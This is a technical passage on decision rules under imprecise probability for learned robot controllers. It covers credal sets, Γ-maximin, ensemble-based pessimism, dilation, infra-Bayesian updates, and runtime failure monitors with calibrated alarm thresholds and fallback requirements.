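Γ-maximin selects braking, because continuing has a lower prevision of only 0.30. Maximising expected payoff under the averaged forecast selects continuing, which has an expected payoff of 0.53, compared with 0.35 for braking. Maximality and E-admissibility allow both actions, since continuing has the higher expected payoff under networks 1 and 3, and braking has the higher expected payoff under network 2.

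Whether the rules agree depends on the value of braking. Under Γ-maximin, the robot brakes if that value is above 0.30, while under the averaged forecast it brakes only if the value is above 0.53. Maximality and E-admissibility allow both actions between 0.30 and 0.70, the range of prices at which Walley's bettor would neither buy nor sell the robot's payoff.

Maximality compares two actions under the same distribution, so it can settle cases that a comparison of intervals leaves open. Suppose the expected payoff of driving with a good tyre ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 across the networks, and a worn tyre lowers it by 0.05 under every network. The worn tyre's interval is then 0.25 to 0.65, which overlaps the good tyre's. Maximality still rejects the worn tyre, because the lower prevision of the good tyre's payoff minus the worn tyre's is 0.05, which is above zero. An engineer should therefore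 subtract the expected payoffs under each network before taking the minimum.

With only two actions, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. They can differ when the robot has a third option, such as slowing down.

| Action | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lower prevision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Slow down | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Brake | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

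Slowing down is maximal because it has a higher expected payoff than continuing under network 2 and a higher one than braking under network 1. It is not E-admissible, because it doesn't have the highest expected payoff under any network or mixture of the networks. Continuing with probability 0.2 and braking otherwise has expected payoffs of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.40 under the three networks, each higher than the payoff of slowing down. If such random choices count as actions, slowing down is no longer maximal either.

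### When a rule leaves several actions

A motor needs a single command, so a controller that uses maximality or E-admissibility needs a second rule to choose among the remaining actions. Γ-maximin would choose braking, and the averaged forecast would favour continuing. Either tie-break gives the same action as it would without the first rule, because maximality never rejects the action that Γ-maximin chooses, and the averaged forecast belongs to the credal set, so its best action is always E-admissible. The first rule is still useful because it shows when the forecasts do not settle the choice. The controller can then take another measurement, ask an operator or hand control to a fallback.

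The controller can also keep to its current action until an alternative is better under every distribution. This prevents small changes in the forecasts from making a robot repeatedly stop and start. It also prevents a more serious problem. Suppose a robot on route A switches to route B, which is better under some distributions and worse under others, and then switches back to A. Maximality can allow both switches, but the robot has driven extra metres and is worse off under every distribution than if it had stayed on A.

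### Pessimistic value ensembles

Many learned controllers already use a form of Γ-maximin, though usually not under that name. In offline reinforcement learning, a program trains a controller only on recorded runs. A value network estimates the total future reward of each action, and the controller picks the action with the highest estimate. This favours actions whose value the network overestimates, often ones that are rare in the recordings. Trying these actions would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline program cannot try them.

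A common approach is to train N value networks and use the lowest of their estimates for each action. This minimum acts as a lower prevision, and choosing the action with the highest minimum is Γ-maximin. The minimum is exactly a lower prevision only if each network's estimate is the expected reward under some distribution, which training does not ensure.

The penalty depends on N and on how independent the networks' errors are. The table assumes normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its last two columns show the average error in the chosen action's estimate when the controller picks the best-looking of ten equally good actions.

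| Networks | Minimum, independent errors | Minimum, correlation 0.9 | Chosen action, independent errors | Chosen action, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.54σ | +1.54σ |
| 2 | −0.56σ | −0.18σ | +0.67σ | +1.3σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ | −0.49σ | −0.71σ | +1.0σ |

When the networks' errors are independent, taking the minimum of two networks' estimates removes more than half of the overestimate of the chosen action's value, and taking the minimum of ten produces an underestimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum of ten still overestimates the value by about 1.0σ, because taking the minimum cannot remove an error that all the networks share.

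The penalty can also accumulate. Value networks learn from targets that add the immediate reward to a discounted estimate of the next state's value. If the program takes the minimum inside this target, much as the robust Bellman equation does, it applies the penalty again at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and independent errors of constant size, the total shortfall would approach 56σ for two networks and 152σ for ten. Real errors are not constant, but the calculation shows why a controller's pessimism does not depend on N alone.

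In 2021, Gaon An and colleagues obtained strong results on standard recorded data sets just by increasing the number of networks, although a simulated hopper needed up to 500. Training the networks to differ more reduced the number required to about a tenth. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum argued in 2022 that each network should learn from its own target, because a shared pessimistic target can produce optimistic estimates.

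### Planning from few observations

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) bases its pessimism on the amount of data rather than on disagreement between networks. In one experiment, a simulated car plans a route from recorded data. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.1, so about 27 per cent of drives along it end in a crash. The short route's expected reward is 20.4. A safe detour takes 26 steps and always earns a reward of 14.

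The planner has 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell but only k of each hazard cell, with k between 1 and 50. It gives each cell an interval for the crash probability, using a relative-likelihood threshold of 0.15. After k visits without a crash, the upper end of the interval is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), which is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The planner then chooses the route with the lowest worst-case bound on the conditional value at risk, here the average loss in the worst tenth of drives. Over 150 data sets, with 1,000 drives for each planned route, it never crashed. A planner that maximised expected reward using the observed crash frequencies crashed in 27 per cent of drives. A third planner minimised the conditional value at risk but also relied on the observed frequencies. It drove into the hazard cells as long as the data contained no crash there, because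 it then estimated the crash probability as zero.

The intervals and the tail-risk objective therefore serve different purposes. The intervals keep the car off the short route while observations are scarce. If the data established a crash probability of exactly 0.1, Γ-maximin applied to expected reward would choose the short route, and the controller would avoid it only by optimizing for the worst tenth of drives.

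Avoiding every crash reduces the average reward from 20.4 to 14. The detour also looks safe only because the planner has 1,000 crash-free observations of each of its 25 intermediate cells, which keeps the worst-case crash probability over those cells to 4.6 per cent. With 20 observations per cell, it would be about 91 per cent, even though the detour contains no hazard.

### Credal Bayesian deep learning

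In the driving experiment, the credal sets come from counts. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, instead start from the choices that the designer of a Bayesian neural network makes before training. Such a network needs a prior, which is a distribution over its weights before it has seen any data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of an output for given weights and input. Designers often choose both by convention. The method keeps several of each:

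1. Specify K priors, such as normal distributions with different means and variances.
2. Specify S likelihoods, for instance by choosing S network architectures.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to every pair, which gives K × S posteriors. Variational inference approximates each one.
4. For a new input, average the forecasts over each posterior to get one predictive distribution per pair.
5. Take the convex hull of these predictive distributions as the credal set.
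6. For each predictive distribution, find the smallest region to which it gives a probability of at least 1 − α. The union of these regions is the final prediction.

Every distribution in the hull gives the union a probability of at least 1 − α, because the union contains every corner's region. If the true distribution lies in the hull, the union covers the true output with at least that probability, but the method has no calibration step to check whether it does.

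Caprio and colleagues recommend using two to five priors and two to five likelihoods, which can mean training 25 networks. They also prove that the credal set is at least as close to the true distribution as any of its members. This follows because the distance to a set is defined as the distance to its nearest member, and they note that it holds for any set of distributions. The nearest member is unknown, so the result does not give a controller a better forecast.

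In tests on four sets of images, the credal method used four networks with the same architecture and different random seeds. When the classifier could reject its most uncertain images, the credal method did better than an averaged ensemble on corrupted digits (78.8 per cent against 76.2 for the area under the accuracy curve) and corrupted clothing (56.0 against 53.1). On the other two sets, the results differed by no more than 0.2 points. The credal method's epistemic uncertainty also detected unfamiliar images best in 11 of 12 tests, although each method calculated uncertainty with a different formula.

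Credal Bayesian networks did less well in a later comparison in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. After training on CIFAR-10, the networks, which used ten priors of different widths, scored 89.2 per cent at detecting house numbers, while the credal wrapper with ten ordinary networks scored 97.1 per cent. The priors came from a software library, so a better choice of priors might narrow the gap.

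### Predicting a racing car

The first case study involves predicting where another racing car will go, so that a driver or controller can plan around it. Caprio and colleagues simulated one-tenth-scale cars on a copy of the Spielberg track, following the centre line, the left side, the right side and an optimal racing line. The networks predicted a car's next several positions from its recent positions, headings and speeds. The data contained 34,686 training examples and 4,336 test examples.

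The baseline used an ensemble of Bayesian networks but merged their forecasts into a single normal distribution. Both methods used the same architecture with different seeds. To create a distribution shift, the researchers trained the networks on the centre, left and right lines and tested them on the optimal line, which has sharper curves.

On this unfamiliar line, the baseline's 95 per cent regions contained the next position 95.0 per cent of the time, and its 99 per cent regions contained it 98.0 per cent of the time. The credal method's regions contained it 98.8 and 99.5 per cent of the time. For the whole predicted path, the credal method's 99 per cent regions had a coverage of 94.3 per cent, below their stated level. According to Caprio and colleagues, the credal method had higher coverage than the baseline in every setting, with and without the shift.

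Higher coverage is an advantage only if it doesn't come simply from larger regions, and the comparison doesn't measure size. The baseline's 95 per cent regions already met their coverage target for the next position. The credal regions with the same target covered more positions than the baseline's 99 per cent regions, but they may also have been larger. Enlarging the baseline's regions to the same average size and comparing coverage again would show whether the credal regions are better shaped or placed.

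Caprio and colleagues attribute their method's caution to broader regions, but the three forecasts of the robot's stopping distance show that this explanation is not always right. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The baseline adds the forecasts' average variance to the sample variance of their means. The table compares the total widths in metres.

| Mean forecasts | 90% region, credal / baseline | 99% region, credal / baseline |
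|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05 m | 0.43 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| 0.80, 1.00 and 1.20 m | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 1.15 |

The credal region is wider than the baseline's when the networks nearly agree, but when they disagree strongly, the baseline's single normal distribution can be so broad that its region is wider.

### Controlling an artificial pancreas

The second case study tests whether different predictions lead to better actions. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. Caprio and colleagues count glucose as unsafe below 70 milligrams per decilitre, where it can lead to loss of consciousness, coma or death, and above 300, where ketoacidosis is a danger. They used virtual patients from the UVa-Padova simulator.

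The networks learned to predict glucose from the last ten glucose and insulin values, using 28,400 samples recorded without meals. In the tests, patients ate meals that were not reported to the controller. Every five minutes, the controller received a mean prediction with lower and upper limits. It planned the next five doses to keep the mean near 120, keep both limits away from the unsafe ranges and use little insulin. It then gave only the first dose and planned again.

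The credal method used either four seeds with one architecture or one seed with four architectures. The table shows how time spent in the unsafe ranges changed relative to the averaged baseline.

| Difference between networks | 90% regions | 95% regions | 99% regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 5.8% more | 5.5% less | 0.6% less |
| Architectures | 6.6% more | 0.9% less | 0.3% less |

The credal method did worse than the baseline at the 90 per cent confidence level and better at 95 and 99, but in both rows of the table the gain was smaller at 99 than at 95. This only partly supports Caprio and colleagues' conclusion that the gains are larger at higher confidence levels. The table also has no measure of random variation, so the differences below 1 per cent may be due to chance. If a patient spent 72 of 720 minutes in an unsafe range under the baseline, the best result would reduce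 that by about four minutes and the worst would increase it by almost five.

The controller uses only the two limits from the credal set and never computes a lower prevision of its cost. Any other method that supplied the same mean and limits would lead to the same doses. The gains at 95 and 99 per cent therefore come from differences in the intervals, and the experiment gives no evidence that the credal set adds anything beyond them. Wider intervals do not explain all the results, because the method did worse at 90 per cent, where its region is most likely to be the wider one.

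### An ensemble that tunes a safety filter

An ensemble can also rule out actions instead of ranking them. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) uses an ensemble to adjust a safety filter while a robot moves. The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. In the simplest version, the filter permits an action only if h would fall no faster than κh per second, where κ is a parameter the designer must choose.

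Suppose the delivery robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and h is its distance from the wall. With κ = 0.5, the filter starts to slow the robot 2 metres from the wall and requires a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. With κ = 2, it starts half a metre from the wall and requires 2 metres per second squared. If the brakes can provide only 1 metre per second squared, no permitted action remains. A low κ avoids this but makes the robot move slowly around every obstacle.

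The method samples candidate settings, and the ensemble predicts the safety risk and progress of each one over a short horizon. The method rejects any setting on which the networks disagree by more than a threshold calibrated with conformal prediction. It then rejects settings whose conditional value at risk is too high, allowing for errors in the predicted distribution. It applies the remaining setting with the best predicted progress.

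This method is more selective about evidence than Γ-maximin. If two networks predict smallest clearances of 0.5 and 2.0 metres, both forecasts are safe, but the method may still reject the setting because they disagree too much. That can be sensible, because strong disagreement suggests that the true clearance may lie outside the range of the forecasts. But when the networks share an error, a dangerous setting can pass both the clearance check and the disagreement check. The proof that the robot stays safe assumes that each accepted setting is valid over its horizon, which the ensemble can only predict.

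The researchers tested the method in simulations of a wheeled robot, a car-like vehicle, two quadrotor models and a vertical-takeoff aircraft. They report that it was less conservative than fixed settings, with low rates of collisions and of cases where no permitted action remained. It also had fewer safety failures than aggressive fixed settings and earlier adaptive methods.

### The cost of caution

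Critics of Γ-maximin object that it can choose an action that is not optimal under any distribution in the credal set. Suppose a person in front of the robot will step to the left or to the right, and the probability of left is between 0.2 and 0.8. Passing on the free side has a utility of 1, trying the blocked side has a utility of 0, and stopping at once has a utility of 0.4. Trying either side has a lower prevision of 0.2, so Γ-maximin selects stopping. But for every probability in the range, trying one of the sides has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so stopping is not E-admissible.

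The robot doesn't know which side is better, but it could toss a coin to choose one, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the person does. Γ-maximin chooses the coin toss if it is one of the available actions, so part of the excessive caution here comes from leaving it out.

A designer can also reduce the pessimism directly by giving some weight to the upper prevision, a rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed. With weight w on the lower prevision of 0.30 and 1 − w on the upper prevision of 0.70, continuing is worth 0.70 − 0.40w. This is more than the 0.35 for braking when w is below 0.875. The robot would therefore continue even with a fairly pessimistic weighting, but the networks' forecasts don't determine the right w.

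Focusing on the worst outcomes can make a controller more cautious than the credal set does. Under network 1 alone, the worst tenth of runs consists of collisions, which have a total probability of 0.02, and runs that stop short, which make up the other 0.08. Their average payoff is −2. A controller that judges this single decision by its worst tenth would therefore brake even if it fully trusted network 1, the most optimistic network.

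*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* measures the effect of such caution in a simulated hospital triage. A program chooses whether to send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a patient with sepsis home incurs a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy patient incurs a loss of 8. The training data contained only about six septic patients with a certain unusual presentation. The table gives the average loss over all cases and over the worst tenth.

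| Method | Worst tenth | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, one network | 10.2 | 1.63 |
| Tail-risk rule with local credal sets | 6.7 | 1.97 |

The method compares patients by their recorded features and widens the local credal set where the training data contain few similar patients. The same tail-risk rule also reduced the cost of the worst cases when used with a single forecast or with the credal wrapper. But these versions sent nearly every patient to intensive care, and their average cost was about three times as high. A credal set is therefore more useful if it is wide only where evidence is missing.

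The advantage also shrank with more data. With 30 unusual septic patients in the training data, the cost of the worst tenth was 6.49 for the local sets, 6.36 for the wrapper and 7.4 for the network that minimised expected cost.

A cautious controller may prevent itself from collecting such data. If the robot brakes whenever it meets a stone floor, its forecasts for stone never improve and it keeps braking. Engineers can avoid this by testing the robot on stone under supervision, where a failure does less harm.

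### When a report widens the interval

New information can widen a probability interval instead of narrowing it. Suppose thousands of runs have shown that a doorway is blocked half the time. The robot now gets a camera that outputs "blocked" or "clear", but a wiring fault may have swapped the two. The engineers know only that the probability of correct wiring, q, is between 0.1 and 0.9, and that whether the wiring is correct is independent of whether the doorway is blocked.

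If the camera reports "blocked", the door is blocked with probability

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

The robot started with a precise probability of 0.5 and now has an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. If the camera reports "clear", the probability that the door is blocked is 1 − q, which also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Critics find it absurd that a robot can predict that either report will leave it less certain.

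Defenders reply that the report makes the probability that the door is blocked depend entirely on the wiring, which did not matter before and about which the engineers know very little. A Bayesian who sets q to 0.5 keeps the probability at 0.5 after either report, but this hides how much that figure depends on an untested assumption. In practice, the engineers can see from the wide interval that they should test the wiring, which they can do simply by showing the camera a door known to be blocked.

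Dilation can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for going to the door if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and a reward of 0.4 for taking a detour in either case. Without the camera, Γ-maximin goes to the door, because the lower prevision of doing so is 0.5, which is more than the detour's 0.4. After either report, that lower prevision falls to 0.1, so the robot takes the detour. Looking at a free report therefore reduces the guaranteed expected reward from 0.5 to 0.4, and a robot that foresaw this would give up as much as 0.1 of reward to keep the camera off.

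### Keeping to a plan

The same example shows how a controller using Γ-maximin can abandon its plan midway. Before the camera reports, the best plan is to go to the door whatever the report, which has a lower prevision of 0.5. A plan that goes only after "clear" has a lower prevision of 0.25. Once a report arrives, Γ-maximin applied to the updated interval no longer selects the original plan.

The simplest remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and follow it. This works for a few reports but soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

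Another remedy is to make the set of distributions rectangular, as the robust Bellman equation requires. The probability that the door is blocked can then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 after each report, whatever it is after the other report. Under this larger set, the probability that the door is clear can be as low as 0.1 even before the camera reports anything, so the robot plans the detour from the start. The plan is consistent, but the robot no longer uses the fact that the door is clear half the time.

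Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who publishes as Diffractor introduced in 2020, changes the update instead. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Each element of its set consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight w and an offset b, and it assigns a payoff f the value

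w E_μ(f) + b.

The agent chooses the action with the highest minimum value over the set. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the update removes them from the distribution and adds the payoff the agent expected from them to the offset.

For the robot, the two extreme elements are q = 0.9 and q = 0.1. If the camera reports "blocked", the offset is the expected payoff from going to the door after a "clear" report, which is 0.45 for q = 0.9 and 0.05 for q = 0.1. The table adds this offset to the payoff from what the robot does now, before the final rescaling, which does not change the ranking.

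| Action after "blocked" | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Take the detour | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The robot keeps to its plan and goes to the door. Its choice now depends on what it would have done after a report it did not receive. Some decision theorists reject this because they think only outcomes that are still possible should matter. Supporters can reply that the original plan had the best guarantee, and that the offset preserves that guarantee.

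The update is linear, so it creates no new corners. This keeps computation manageable because a program only has to store the corners of the set, much as it stores the members of an ensemble. The theory allows weighted mixtures as well as unweighted sets, so engineers could put weights on networks with a known record and leave the type of floor without a probability. When the set has one element and all uncertainty is weighted, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

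Aryal and colleagues report that their agent had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best policy's reward) than classical learning agents in an environment with unweighted uncertainty. The agent also chose the best option in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money based on what it expects the agent to choose. Their program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it cannot yet control a robot whose actions change what it observes next.

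## Raising an alarm when the ensemble disagrees

Engineers can use an ensemble to monitor a learned controller without changing how the controller chooses its actions. A program called a runtime monitor computes the networks' disagreement at every step and compares it with a threshold. If the disagreement exceeds the threshold, the robot slows down, switches to a simpler controller or asks a person to take over. This prevents an accident only if the disagreement rises early enough and the fallback can handle the situation at that point.

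### Two early monitors

In imitation learning, a novice network learns to copy an expert controller. It learns more if it sometimes acts itself and reaches states that the expert would avoid, but some of those states are dangerous. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets an ensemble of novices act only if the variance of their actions is below a threshold (the doubt rule) and their average action is close enough to the expert's (the discrepancy rule). Otherwise, the expert acts.

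They compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks and repeating each experiment 30 times. With the doubt rule alone, no run failed in any of the six rounds of training. The discrepancy rule alone led to failures at both thresholds tested, partly because the novice sometimes agreed with the expert by chance in dangerous states. After deployment, there is usually no expert to compare with, so only the doubt rule can be used.

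The doubt rule treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where the expert must often pass close to danger. If the delivery robot drives through a narrow doorway every day, its networks' outputs will agree there, although a small steering error would make it hit the frame.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) tested graded responses to uncertainty on a simulated car that steers from camera images. The controller was a Bayesian neural network, so sampling its weights gave many slightly different networks. The monitor measured confidence as the share of these networks whose steering angle was close to the chosen one. If confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 0.6 it braked and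 handed over control. If confidence was 0.7 or higher but the mutual information exceeded 0.45, the car only slowed down.

The monitor raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90 (each ±0.05) when a vehicle was parked 40 metres ahead in unfamiliar conditions. In the training environment, the car stayed safe and never stopped to request help. The researchers chose the thresholds by studying how uncertainty rose in simulated runs of the same controller, so the monitor may work less well with other obstacles or weather.

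### What to compare

The simplest monitor compares the networks' actions. Suppose a person stands in front of the delivery robot, and half the networks steer left while the other half steer right. Either action would avoid the person, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily come from ignorance. An alarm is unnecessary if the robot follows one network, but essential if it executes the average action, because it would then drive straight at the person.

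A single policy that chooses its actions at random raises the same difficulty, because it may have learned several valid ways to do a task. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore use entropy instead of variance. Their monitor, FIPER, samples a batch of action plans, sorts their values into bins and computes the entropy. Actions split evenly between two bins have an entropy of 1 bit, however far apart the bins are, while actions spread evenly over 16 bins have 4 bits.

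Comparing the networks' predicted states can reveal disagreement that comparing their actions would miss. All three networks may command braking but predict stopping distances of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres. However, predicting states requires a model of the dynamics, and the predictions may also differ in ways that don't matter, such as the colour of the next camera image.

The monitor should raise an alarm when the interval of predicted scores is wide or its lower bound is too low. Differences between predicted scores matter by definition, but the width is zero if every network predicts that a collision is certain. An imprecise neural network trained only on start states would need training on states from the middle of runs before the monitor could use it.

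### Thresholds for whole runs

The monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm in a longer run. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent per step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 500 steps without a false alarm is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. The table shows the share of successful runs with at least one false alarm, first for independent steps and then for a score that changes only every 50 steps.

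| False-alarm rate per step | Independent steps | Score changes every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, but engineers rarely know how strongly. They don't need to know if they calibrate on whole runs, as for the band around the robot's path. For example, they can record the peak disagreement in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th smallest peak. A new successful run that is exchangeable with those 99 then has at most a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm.

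A constant threshold can be too high for the parts of a run where scores are normally low, so FIPER uses a threshold that changes over time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *SAFE* (2025) do the same. At each time, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that time plus a margin. Calibration sets the margin so that the whole score curve of a new successful run stays below the threshold with a chosen probability.

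With few calibration runs, the actual false-alarm rate is uncertain. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 calibration runs per task. If engineers set a constant threshold at the highest value among 20 successful runs, the false-alarm rate averages 4.8 per cent across possible calibration sets, but there is a 12 per cent chance that their own set gives a rate above 10 per cent.

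Calibrating the monitor on successful runs doesn't guarantee that it will catch any particular share of failures, because even a monitor that outputs random numbers can meet the 5 per cent limit on false alarms.

The limit may also fail in new conditions. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors for a two-armed robot in a familiar setting. They then gave the robot a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or a green towel after training it only with white and grey ones. Most monitors became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but engineers have no such runs when the robot first arrives.

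### Time to react

FIPER adds up its scores over a sliding time window, so a brief spike doesn't necessarily cause an alarm. It also uses a second signal from random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful runs. The trained network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations. FIPER raises an alarm only when both this error and the action entropy exceed their thresholds. The combined false-alarm rate can't be higher than that of either signal alone, but FIPER misses any failure that pushes only one of them above its threshold.

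A longer window also delays the alarm. If the robot moves at speed v, the window and the computation together take t seconds, and the brakes provide a deceleration of b, the distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2b).

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second, it needs 5 metres.

Computation alone can use up much of this time. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed seven ways of estimating uncertainty for a large robot policy on an A100 graphics processor, and each took between 0.5 and 2.1 seconds per decision. For smaller policies, Xu and colleagues measured about 0.04 seconds for their own learned score for unusual observations and 1.45 seconds for STAC, a method that samples 256 action plans and checks whether they are consistent with the previous ones.

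STAC also detected failures too late in nearly all of the simulated tests. Its average alarm came after a successful run would normally have finished, and by then a simple time limit could catch many of the same failures.

Signals available at the start tend to predict failure less well. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured how much a policy's actions changed when the researchers reworded its instruction. At the first step, this change predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.60. Two other signals reached 0.70 to 0.79 by about step 12, but little time was left to intervene. These results come from one policy under one kind of shift.

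An early alarm is not always a correct prediction. In two sets of simulated tasks in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor raised 29 to 38 per cent of its alarms before the failure began. Some of these may have correctly predicted the failure, but others may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for an unrelated reason.

### Monitors for large robot policies

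Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short plan of robot actions. Many use flow matching, which turns random noise into a plan in small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity that gives the direction and size of the next change.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compare these velocities across a small ensemble. Their method follows one member's path from noise to plan and evaluates another member's velocity at the same points. The uncertainty score is the sum of the squared differences, weighting later steps more heavily. Because both members start from the same noise, the score reflects differences between the networks rather than the randomness of a single policy. They report that the method's overall accuracy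 in detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also tested ensembles of two separately trained policies. The ensembles performed best on three simulated manipulation tasks from the robomimic collection. Their own method, CoMP, needs only one trained policy. It estimates how much the plan would vary if the last layer's weights took other values that fit the training data. On nine harder tasks, the better version of CoMP classified 79.4 per cent of runs correctly, with an average detection time of 47 per cent of the maximum run length. CoMP's additional data need about 1 per cent or less of the ensemble's storage.

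The nine tasks had success rates between 30 and 70 per cent, so failures were much more common than they should be in a deployed system. Suppose a monitor detects 80 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 20 per cent of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 80 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 2 per cent of runs fail, only 7.5 per cent of its alarms are correct, and operators may start to ignore the monitor.

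Tests on real robots are small. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports an AUROC of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 13 per cent for a monitor that uses a policy's internal features. But the monitor learned from at most 11 failures on one task and 14 on the other, and the interval around the AUROC runs from 0.64 to 1.00.

Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on hardware. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. These figures average the best result among several scores, and an engineer could not know in advance which score would do best. A balanced accuracy of 76 per cent could mean that the monitor detects 57 per cent of failures with false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, or 72 per cent of failures with false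 alarms in 20 per cent.

### Cheaper signals

Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because ensembles take a lot of computation and because random network distillation had done better in earlier work. But that advantage may not extend to new tasks. *SAFE* compared failure detectors on three vision-language-action models in simulation. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC, in per cent, on tasks they had not been trained on.

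| Signal | Trained on failed runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, a small network that reads the policy's internal features | Yes | 78.0 |
| Distance between internal features and those of earlier runs | Yes | 73.9 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions (gripper commands) | No | 70.8 |
| Random network distillation | Yes | 66.0 |

SAFE did best and added less than a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten actions made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower. SAFE had the advantage of learning from labelled failures, which the sampling methods did not use. The ten samples also came from a single policy, so their spread does not measure disagreement between separately trained networks.

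In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how sharply the path from noise to plan bends. The policy already computes this path, so the signal takes almost no extra computation. They report that it matched or outperformed detectors that need extra training or sampling. Its rank correlation with the spread of resampled plans varied from 0.38 to 0.83 across models and tasks. The path also bends when several actions are valid, so the signal mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

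CoMP did outperform a trained two-member ensemble in another experiment by Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, although the task was to choose demonstrations for further training. Choosing them with CoMP raised the policy's success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points over random choice, a larger gain than with the ensemble. CoMP needed 75 megabytes of additional data, while the ensemble's second policy took up 1.2 gigabytes.

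### What the fallback has to do

An alarm keeps the robot safe only if the fallback meets several conditions:

- At the moment of handover, the system is in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
- The fallback doesn't depend on the part that failed. If sunlight has blinded the camera, a backup controller that uses the same camera is no help.
- It works in the conditions that caused the alarm. A braking routine designed for linoleum may stop too late on stone.
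- It leaves the system somewhere safe until help arrives. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but a drone can't stop its motors in mid-air.

The first condition determines the latest useful time for an alarm. In the pendulum experiment, the expert's motor had too little torque to recover from every position. Menda and colleagues therefore counted a run as a failure when it left the expert's basin of attraction, the set of states from which the expert could bring the pendulum to rest. The expert must take over while the pendulum is still in this set, so the alarm has to come earlier if the switch takes time. *EnsembleDAgger* avoids much of this delay because, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert supplies an action at every step, which a person who has to walk over to a stopped robot cannot do.

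*Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) uses a similar idea without an ensemble. A robot patrols a maze, and its uncertainty about each part of the maze grows while it is elsewhere. The monitor raises an alarm when the state leaves an invariant set, which it would never leave if the patrol were working correctly. In the tests, these alarms came before the uncertainty reached its critical limit, while an alarm at the limit would have come too late to prevent the violation.

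A robot with a monitor and a poor fallback can be less safe than one with no monitor. Suppose that 10 per cent of runs would fail without a monitor, that the monitor detects 80 per cent of these failures in time, and that the fallback succeeds equally often after correct and false alarms.

| False alarms in otherwise successful runs | Success rate of the fallback | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 10% |
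| 5% | 90% | 3.25% |
| 5% | 50% | 8.25% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% |

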